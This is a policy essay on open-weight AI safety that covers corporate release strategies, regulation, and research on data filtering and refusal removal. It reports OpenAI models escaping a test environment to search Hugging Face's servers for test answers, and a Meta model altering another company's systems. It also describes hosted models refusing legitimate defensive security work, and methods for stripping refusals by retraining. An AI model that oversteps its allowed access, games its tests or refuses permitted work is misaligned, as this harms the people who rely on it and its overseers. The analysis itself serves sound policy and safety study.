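Some developers and researchers think that everyone who runs a computer system should help repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and that open weights let them all do so. They accept that a developer gives up filters, usage logs and account bans when it publishes a model, but argue that users gain protections that a hosted model cannot fully match. Anyone can examine the model without permission. A hospital can run it on records that it would never send to an outside company, or retrain it as a security tool. Nobody can switch it off or change it without the user's consent. Someone who downloads the weights keeps the version they tested, whereas ChatGPT users received an update that made the model flatter them because OpenAI changed it on its own servers.

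*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) sets out much of this case. It reports on a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. Staff of Meta and Mistral, which both publish model weights, helped write it. The paper treats safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. In this view, companies that build on open models have to do much of the safety work.

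They also admit that this is harder than it sounds. Most closed models sold through an API come with some filters, while a company using an open model has to assemble its own from tools that often overlap and don't work together. Defences against instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads were still limited. The meeting produced a research agenda, but nobody there measured whether open systems are safer in practice.

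### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a more political argument in the company's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He doubts that anyone can make a single superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, good for everybody, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some over others. He thinks safety comes from many people and institutions having enough power to check one another, as they do in a democracy or a market.

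He argues that if only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, he says, people would use it to repair every system, and the world would be more secure than it is today.

The second half of the thought experiment works only if repair keeps pace with attack. Zuckerberg expects it to, because defenders such as the police and the military will have more computing power to run the same models and will sometimes have better ones. But defenders can have better models only if somebody keeps those models from everyone else for a time. Zuckerberg proposes something close to this, with AI companies giving the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can repair critical systems early.

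Zuckerberg's argument is weaker for biology, where there is no quick equivalent of a software patch. He favors controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the approval of new treatments, and changing strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. By then it would be too late to withdraw a dangerous model whose weights were public.

The essay commits Meta to less than its argument might suggest, because Zuckerberg promises to resume releasing only "some" open models, not the strongest ones. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer and would follow with a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. The essay does not give the criteria, and the board may find it hard to overrule Zuckerberg, who acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled.

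Zuckerberg also promises a private mode for Meta's personal AI agents in which even Meta cannot see what users do. Because Meta would run this service itself, it could monitor users' activity for misuse, but it would give up that form of monitoring in private mode. He wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but he doesn't explain how Meta would spot them in private mode.

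### Thinking Machines' staged path

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* is more cautious. The company accepts that release is irreversible and that nobody knows whether powerful open models will help attackers or defenders more. It concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe, and that a developer must judge both the model and how prepared the world is for it.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and a smaller version on dangerous knowledge, harmful requests and misuse of tools. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Like OpenAI with gpt-oss, the company also tested retrained copies. These copies did no better on weapons and hacking tasks than existing open models, so the company concluded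 that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines would open access to a stronger model in stages. Selected defenders would use it first through an API, to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would get monitored access before any release of weights, so that the company could see what kinds of misuse to expect. The company might stop at any stage if the evidence was bad. Until it published the weights, it would rely on the same server-side safeguards as a closed developer. It hopes that society's defences will have improved by the time those safeguards disappear.

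The company commits to choosing the most open option the evidence supports. It also plans to fund outside safety research on Tinker and to publish a fuller framework with conditions for stopping. It has not yet said what evidence would move a model to the next stage or how it would measure society's readiness, so outsiders cannot check whether it is following the path. Inkling was also an easy case, because people could already download models at least as dangerous.

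### The attack on Hugging Face

Advocates of openness cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as their main real example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains how the company used AI to respond.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data, or the stolen credentials in it, left the company.

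*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models that refused "a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's later summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), credits open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with helping to decipher most of the agent's encrypted commands.

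Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its models had escaped a test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers. OpenAI said it had been testing the models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off.

Some accounts of the attack give GLM-5.2, an open model, too much credit. Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities, and CNA's headline, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, suggests that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure says that GLM-5.2 analysed the logs. It doesn't say which model detected the attack, or that GLM-5.2 repaired anything.

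The incident shows that safeguards on a hosted model can obstruct a defender responding to an attack, and that a model on the defender's own machines avoids this problem. It doesn't show that only an open model could have helped. OpenAI has a trusted-access programme for security work, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, a hosted model might have done the analysis, though Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive logs to an outsider. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

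Hugging Face was not the only team to meet such refusals. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the writer's team, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker. These two cases show that the problem is real, but not how common it is.

The attack is also evidence against the idea that a model is harmless as long as its developer keeps the weights, because one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports a similar embarrassment for Meta, one of whose models hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared.

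### Outsiders find flaws

The case for openness combines three claims that need different evidence. The claim that outsiders find flaws has the best support. Thinking Machines points out that researchers studying open-weight models learned how shallow refusal training is. They found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, which a user can remove, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

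Outside testing can begin as soon as the weights are public. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after its release. Even a competitor can test the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes how Anthropic removed the refusals from Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 and measured how little resistance remained, a test Z.ai could not run on Claude because Claude's weights are not public.

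But finding a flaw does not repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Zuckerberg compares open models to open-source software, which he says is more secure because many people find its weaknesses and users can easily upgrade. The comparison holds only in part. Users have a reason to install a software patch because it usually protects them, but a repair to a model's refusals protects other people from the user, so a criminal will keep the old version.

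Supporters of wide distribution reply that many flaws hurt the user. A company whose AI agent obeys instructions hidden in an email will want the corrected model. Developers can also use what outsiders learn to improve their next models, including closed ones. Outside scrutiny is therefore most useful for preventing accidents and improving later models, and least useful for stopping deliberate misuse of a model already in circulation.

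### Defenders gain capability

Hugging Face's experience is direct evidence that an open model can help defenders, and other evidence suggests the benefit is wider. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 was about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. Thinking Machines adds that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

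Attackers can use the same abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, even before anyone removed its safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close behind Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model at developing exploits. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI had reached a similar conclusion.

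In response, François and colleagues quote a US government agency, which says security specialists generally agree that publishing security tools has helped defenders more than their adversaries. That experience is relevant, but most of those tools needed a skilled person to direct them, whereas the agent that attacked Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions without one.

Another reply, from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, is that attackers already use AI agents and ignore any guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). This is a good reason to let defenders use models as strong as the ones attackers have, but not to publish a model stronger than anything attackers can get.

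Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, would keep the safeguards and give different users different levels of access. That would have helped Hugging Face, a well-known company that could easily prove its identity. It would do less for a volunteer who maintains widely used software, or for a small hospital that no AI company has vetted. These defenders can download open weights without applying for access. However, a small hospital may have neither the hardware to run a large model nor the staff to act on what the model finds, and would probably depend on a security firm or its software supplier.

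Defenders also need time to repair their systems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. A large cloud company might finish urgent repairs in that time, but a hospital with old equipment may need months, and attackers can search for every system still unrepaired.

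### Power stays dispersed

The claim about power rests mainly on history and on thought experiments like Zuckerberg's, but recent events give it some support. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers who depended on those models had no copies they could keep using. Hugging Face, by contrast, could use a Chinese company's model in its own emergency without permission from that company or any government.

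Open weights may not be necessary for this. Several competing closed developers would also divide power, and a customer refused by one could try another. That protection fails if they all adopt the same restriction or obey the same government. Publishing weights doesn't spread computing power. Zuckerberg worries that an AI able to improve itself could become more powerful than all others combined, and he proposes that Meta, other leading developers and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to prevent it. Much of the power would then stay with a few large companies, and most people would use Meta's "personal superintelligence" on terms that Meta sets.

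Critics also point out that the people making this argument profit from openness. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", although Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. Delangue's company is built around open models. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning and recommends hosted fine-tuning as a step toward open weights.

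Hugging Face and Meta have a business interest in wide distribution, which is a reason to check their claims, as it is with closed developers and their interests. Hugging Face's account of the refusals is credible partly because the company named the model it used and sent its complaint to the providers, who could dispute it. Meta's commitment to dispersed power is harder to check, and would be more convincing if Meta published a model that competitors could use against Meta's own products, or gave its board the power to require this.

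## The view that different means should reach one safety outcome

Meta and Thinking Machines cannot filter or monitor downloaded copies of their models. A regulator who wants them to be as safe as OpenAI could adopt outcome equivalence, a policy that sets a limit on residual risk (the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place) and lets each developer choose how to stay under it.

On this view, a regulator would judge each company only by how much risk remains after its precautions. To keep a model from helping people break into hospital computers, a company that sells an API might vet its customers, filter their requests and close suspicious accounts. A company that publishes weights might remove hacking material from the training data, give the hospitals' software suppliers early access, and hold back any model that becomes dangerous after hostile retraining.

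### The case for a single ceiling

If a hacker steals a patient's records, she has no reason to care which safeguard failed. But a rule that lists safeguards has to suit a particular release channel. If the list includes account bans, nobody can lawfully publish weights, even for a harmless model. If it includes only what an open developer can do, API sellers may drop inexpensive filters. California's legislature faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Nobody can do that with downloaded weights, so the bill's sponsor limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control.

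A shared limit on acceptable risk also stops a company from escaping scrutiny by publishing a model's weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that developers should have to reduce risk to an acceptable level whether or not they release the weights, which he regards as a separate business decision. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it reached the internet because of an outside tester's configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that model from the same tests. He is right about this kind of accident, because it can happen before the weights are released.

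Developers would also gain from inventing better safeguards. A company that made refusals survive retraining could publish a stronger model under the same limit on harm, but the improvement would not count under a fixed list of required safeguards. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished with it. He was arguing against regulation in general, but his complaint applies mainly to rules that name particular safeguards, because a limit on harm need not change whenever filters do.

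Some supporters of open models accept a condition of this kind. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading American developers be able to cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The institute believes such models exist but concedes that their range may be narrow.

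### Three ways to write a rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three types of regulation. A technology-based rule prescribes a practice, such as running a particular filter. A performance-based rule, such as a limit on factory emissions, sets a result and leaves the method open. A management-based rule requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. Under many food-safety rules, for example, each factory identifies where contamination could enter and sets its own controls there.

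In this framework, the best choice depends on whether the regulator can measure results and how similar the companies are. A performance rule works only if the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. If it can't, but the companies are similar, it can prescribe one practice for all of them. If results are hard to measure and the companies differ, management rules are usually the most workable choice.

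AI developers differ so much that a safeguard that is easy for an API seller may be impossible for a company that publishes weights. Their safety results are also hard to measure. An inspector can sample a factory's smoke every week, but a model might help to start an epidemic only once in 20 years, so regulators would have to rely on tests that try to predict such harm. Even common misuse mostly goes uncounted when people run a model on their own machines.

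Companies can also pass a test without achieving the result it is meant to measure. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer could likewise train a model to do well on the regulator's questions without reducing similar dangers that the questions don't cover. Coglianese (2017) warns in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that support for performance rules has been largely theoretical, with little evidence of how well they work, and advises regulators to look closely at enforcement.

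Holding developers to the same safety outcome while letting them choose the means therefore calls for a performance rule, and the AI industry is badly suited to one. This isn't a decisive objection, but it helps explain why legislators have mostly written other kinds of rules.

### European rules

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not count as free and open-source if it forbids commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licence, restricts companies with very many users.

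The waiver ends once a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties apply to open and closed models alike. They are mainly management rules, because the Act gives no figure for how much risk may remain. However, the Act's preamble describes early notice to regulators as especially important for open models, because compliance may be harder to achieve after publication.

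The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closer to outcome equivalence. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer defines in advance how much of each systemic risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. Its safeguards must suit the way it releases the model and withstand attacks such as retraining. Examples include data filtering, refusal training, input and output filters, and withholding the weights at first.

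The same wording therefore requires different safeguards in different channels. A filter may be robust on a developer's own servers, but not in a download, where any user can delete it. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. The Code instead encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before publication, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model.

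A developer may also argue by comparison. It can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk if three conditions hold:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- No known difference in the models' abilities, safeguards or conditions of use would be likely to raise the risk.

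The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. The reference model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code was published. In either case, there must be no good grounds for thinking its risk is unacceptable.

The condition about safeguards matters most for open release. A company could not justify releasing a downloadable model by citing identical scores from its own hosted version, because users who download the model can retrain it and run it without the hosted version's filters. The company could instead compare the model with an older open-weight one. This shortcut helps developers of less capable models more than frontier developers, whose new models usually score higher than any earlier model.

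Security duties also depend on how a model is released. A developer must protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that people can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little. But this means one company's decision to publish a model's weights can lower the security that the Code expects of others.

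Under the Code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so there is no common limit. The Code also binds only the developers that sign it. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues called the worldwide response uncertain, especially among developers of open models, though the French company Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act but can show compliance in another way.

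### State laws

Three American states have measures aimed at frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the developer of such a model has over $500 million in yearly revenue, it must publish and follow a framework explaining how it judges whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no limit on how likely such harm may be. SB 53 is therefore a management rule, and a developer with a lax framework may find the law easier to obey than one with a strict framework.

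SB 53 makes little distinction between release channels. Its definition of deployment is broad enough to include giving people a copy of the model, though the requirement to describe how weights are secured covers only unreleased weights. Whichever channel it uses, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but a company that cannot see how people use its model will discover fewer incidents. A regulator might conclude from the lower count that open models cause fewer incidents.

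The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a vague performance rule, and it made no exception for published weights. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

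### The American tests that left out open models

The federal government has chosen voluntary testing. A June 2026 executive order lets developers submit a model up to 30 days before release so that officials can test its hacking ability against classified benchmarks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licences, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

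On 4 August, officials told AI companies that they would not run these tests on open-weight models, according to two unnamed sources in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. The framework is unpublished, but people briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It apparently doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, a company would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it.

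These tests mainly give the government information and some time to prepare. They are not a performance rule either, since nobody has published a pass mark. Their role as advance notice makes the exemption harder to defend, because notice is more useful when nobody can withdraw the model later.

One practical reason for the exemption was that voluntary tests depend on cooperation. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says they were "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. This is a good reason not to expect much from Moonshot, but it doesn't explain the exemption for Meta. MacCarthy attributes the decision partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, which had been fighting possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks they were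 right to oppose a ban on openness but wrong to win an exemption from safety duties.

Critics also objected to the uneven result. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the exemption covers the models that worry Washington most, the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that come close to the American frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic would benefit if its open competitors faced the same delay, but outcome equivalence also requires reviewing both.

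The decision may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials at the same meeting said they were considering extending the tests to open models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cites a WIRED report of 12 August that the White House planned to include them once they reached frontier level. A Russian trade report, *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as examples of that level and stresses that this was a plan without published criteria. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

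Even the reported extension would not hold the channels to the same level of risk. Tse and colleagues argue that a published model becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. If so, testing should begin earlier for open models, but under the plan it would begin only once they matched the best closed ones.

The White House has since added a broader promise, a one-page accord that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, and accept outside audits. The accord is a voluntary form of management-based regulation. A company can keep this promise for models that run on its own servers, but it cannot monitor copies that others have downloaded.

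Stronger rules may follow. A federal task force created in October has 120 days to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

### Whether equal outcomes would ban open release

Defenders of open weights suspect that a common limit on risk would in effect ban open release of some very capable models. If a model can stay below the limit only with filters, monitoring and account bans, nobody can publish its weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without those safeguards.

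MacCarthy accepts this consequence. He writes that safety reviews would be ineffective without a ban on models that fail them. Tony Peng, a journalist he quotes, objects that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or use them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all of which US law can reach. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, as bans have done with stolen credit cards. That would probably deter casual users but do much less to stop a well-equipped criminal group, which needs only one copy. MacCarthy concedes that stopping people beyond US jurisdiction would take international cooperation, especially with China.

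Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions can stop capable models from spreading. He told Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that he saw no alternative to open models. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies.

The ceiling would be stricter if the regulator counted a model's total risk rather than only its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model and an American company then wants to publish an equally capable one. A regulator that counts total risk would block the American model, although doing so may protect almost nobody. Under a marginal risk rule, the American model would pass because the Chinese model had already made the same capabilities available. That rule would give developers a reason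 to wait for a less cautious competitor to publish first, and they could use each new release to justify the next.

A ceiling on risk need not rule out a model's open release permanently, because the remaining risk falls as defenders fix their systems. Holding all developers to the same safety outcome is therefore compatible with delayed open release, though probably not with publishing every frontier model on the day it is ready.

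### Whether flexibility would excuse weak safeguards

People who worry more about misuse object that a developer could say its own mix of measures is as good as a rival's filters and monitoring. Nobody could refute that claim without a way to measure the outcome.

MacCarthy rejects the claim that testing open models is pointless because users can remove their guardrails. He argues that people can also remove a closed model's safety features through fine-tuning. But the developer of a closed model can watch for such fine-tuning and stop it. If a regulator tests only the guarded version of an open model, it learns little about the altered copies that criminals will use. Holding both models to an equal standard would require a harder test of the open model, run with its refusals already removed.

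Management rules are open to similar abuse. Coglianese and Lazer (2001) observe in *Management-Based Regulation* that such rules shift discretion from the regulator to the company, and they warn in a later article that "good management" is ambiguous. Experience in environmental protection is only moderately encouraging. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that these methods can help the environment, but that their effects are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for them to be the main form of protection. AI companies may do better or worse than polluters, but there is little reason to assume that a published plan will be enough.

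A regulator could limit the problem by requiring a few practices and using a ceiling for the rest. For example, an open developer would have to test a retrained copy before publication, and an API seller would have to monitor for misuse. Companies would lose some of the freedom that makes outcome equivalence attractive, but they could no longer replace an available safeguard with an assurance that they had an equally good one.

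The regulator would also have to decide whose safeguards count. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an AI agent receives. A bank that runs an open model in a locked-down environment may be very safe, but the developer deserves little credit for this, because the next user may give the same model unrestricted access to the internet.

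Someone independent also has to check the developers' claims. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the federal task force, said the government was not "just going to sit around" and wait for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The obvious body to do this is the federal testing centre formerly called CAISI, which assessed GLM-5.2 in July. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

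## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

How far the four views disagree depends partly on how much protection a developer can build into a model before people download it, which researchers can measure. If protections inside the weights worked as well as filters and account bans do on a server, Z.ai could publish a model and be as safe as a company that sells an API. The way a developer releases its models would then restrict which safety methods it could use without limiting how safe it could be.

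### Filtering the training data

Training-data filtering has the best evidence, much of which comes from one experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text on dangerous biology, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford.

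Their filter has two steps. First, a program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 examples to tell dangerous biology from ordinary text. The program discards any document the classifier scores above a set threshold.

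Suppose the collection holds a cake recipe, a news story about a measles outbreak and a paper on what makes a flu virus spread more easily. The recipe passes the first step. The story and the paper both mention pathogens and transmission, so they go to the classifier, which should keep the story and discard the paper. A cruder filter would skip the classifier and discard both. O'Brien and colleagues used the cruder filter for the main part of training, where it removed 8.4% of documents, and tried both filters in a shorter final stage.

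The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. But the filter also removed a good deal of harmless science. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

### What the filtered models withstood

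The models were small, with 6.9 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format that never presented the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

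The researchers then retrained the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). That was more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either. Companies often retrain models on their own documents, which can accidentally damage other safeguards.

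O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material, since the relatively harmless material they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce. Casper and colleagues, whose paper shares its two lead authors with *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear whether this would be a meaningful obstacle. It would have to stop every skilled group willing to share its work.

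The experiment also doesn't show whether filtering works as well on a frontier model. The researchers stopped training once the models passed 50% on the standard biology test, so the models were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers also ran the attacks themselves and think other attacks would probably recover more.

The UK AI Security Institute and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* both cite the tenfold advantage, but they are repeating this experiment's result, not confirming it. Better support comes from Anthropic, which also found, according to the institute, that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

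### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well. This is a serious limit of filtering for models used as AI agents, which can search the web and read what they find.

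Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, did better on this test. It scrambles a model's internal activity only when the model processes harmful material. Models with this protection often failed to answer even when given the abstract. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best overall protection, but every safeguard the researchers tried failed when they both retrained the model and supplied the information.

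They argue that the danger is smaller than it looks, because someone who can find the right paper for the model could read it himself. This argument is weaker if he can't understand the paper but the model can explain it. On the other hand, human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, so a model without knowledge of biology may also search badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

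The same weakness can be useful to a company that hosts its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, then let only trusted researchers connect the model to a database containing it. A company that publishes weights can't restrict access this way, because anyone can connect a downloaded model to any database. Filtering still helps that company, but gives it less control over who can use the model with dangerous information.

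The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that confident errors would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't work, and adding the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-biology test, perhaps because the documents made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### OpenAI's weaker result

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss with much less effect. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. They expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology than OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well on general tests but whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Instead, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general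 ability would predict, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it may seem to, because a large model may need to read a fact only a few times to learn it, and could still do so from half a dataset. The comparison is also less controlled, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed only in whether their data was filtered. Casper and colleagues interpret the two results to mean that filtering can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how a developer does it. They add that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

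A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence of safety for a regulator. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't report how much data they removed. A regulator that wants equal outcomes would have to test what knowledge the finished model contains and what it can relearn.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Much of the biology knowledge they wanted to remove is of this kind. For example, a model is unlikely to work out the results of a particular virus experiment from unrelated documents.

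Filtering has less effect on a model's general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, because these don't depend on particular facts. In two other studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. One suggested explanation is that a model must recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

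Hacking depends partly on facts, such as the details of a known flaw, but also on the ability to read code, notice a mistake and test its effects. A model learns these skills from ordinary programming, most of which would stay in the training data even if the developer removed every document about attacks. Removing the programming too would ruin the model for customers who want it to write software. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem. Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro fit this account, since filtering only partly reduced the model's hacking ability.

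Even a successful filter would make a model less useful for some legitimate work. A hospital's security staff may look for weaknesses with the same program that a criminal would use to break in. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because it could interpret real attack commands, and a model trained without such material might have been little help. In biology, few customers would miss detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. Filtering can therefore narrow the gap between open and hosted models in biology, but in cybersecurity a company that hosts its model keeps a larger advantage.

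### Safeguards added after training

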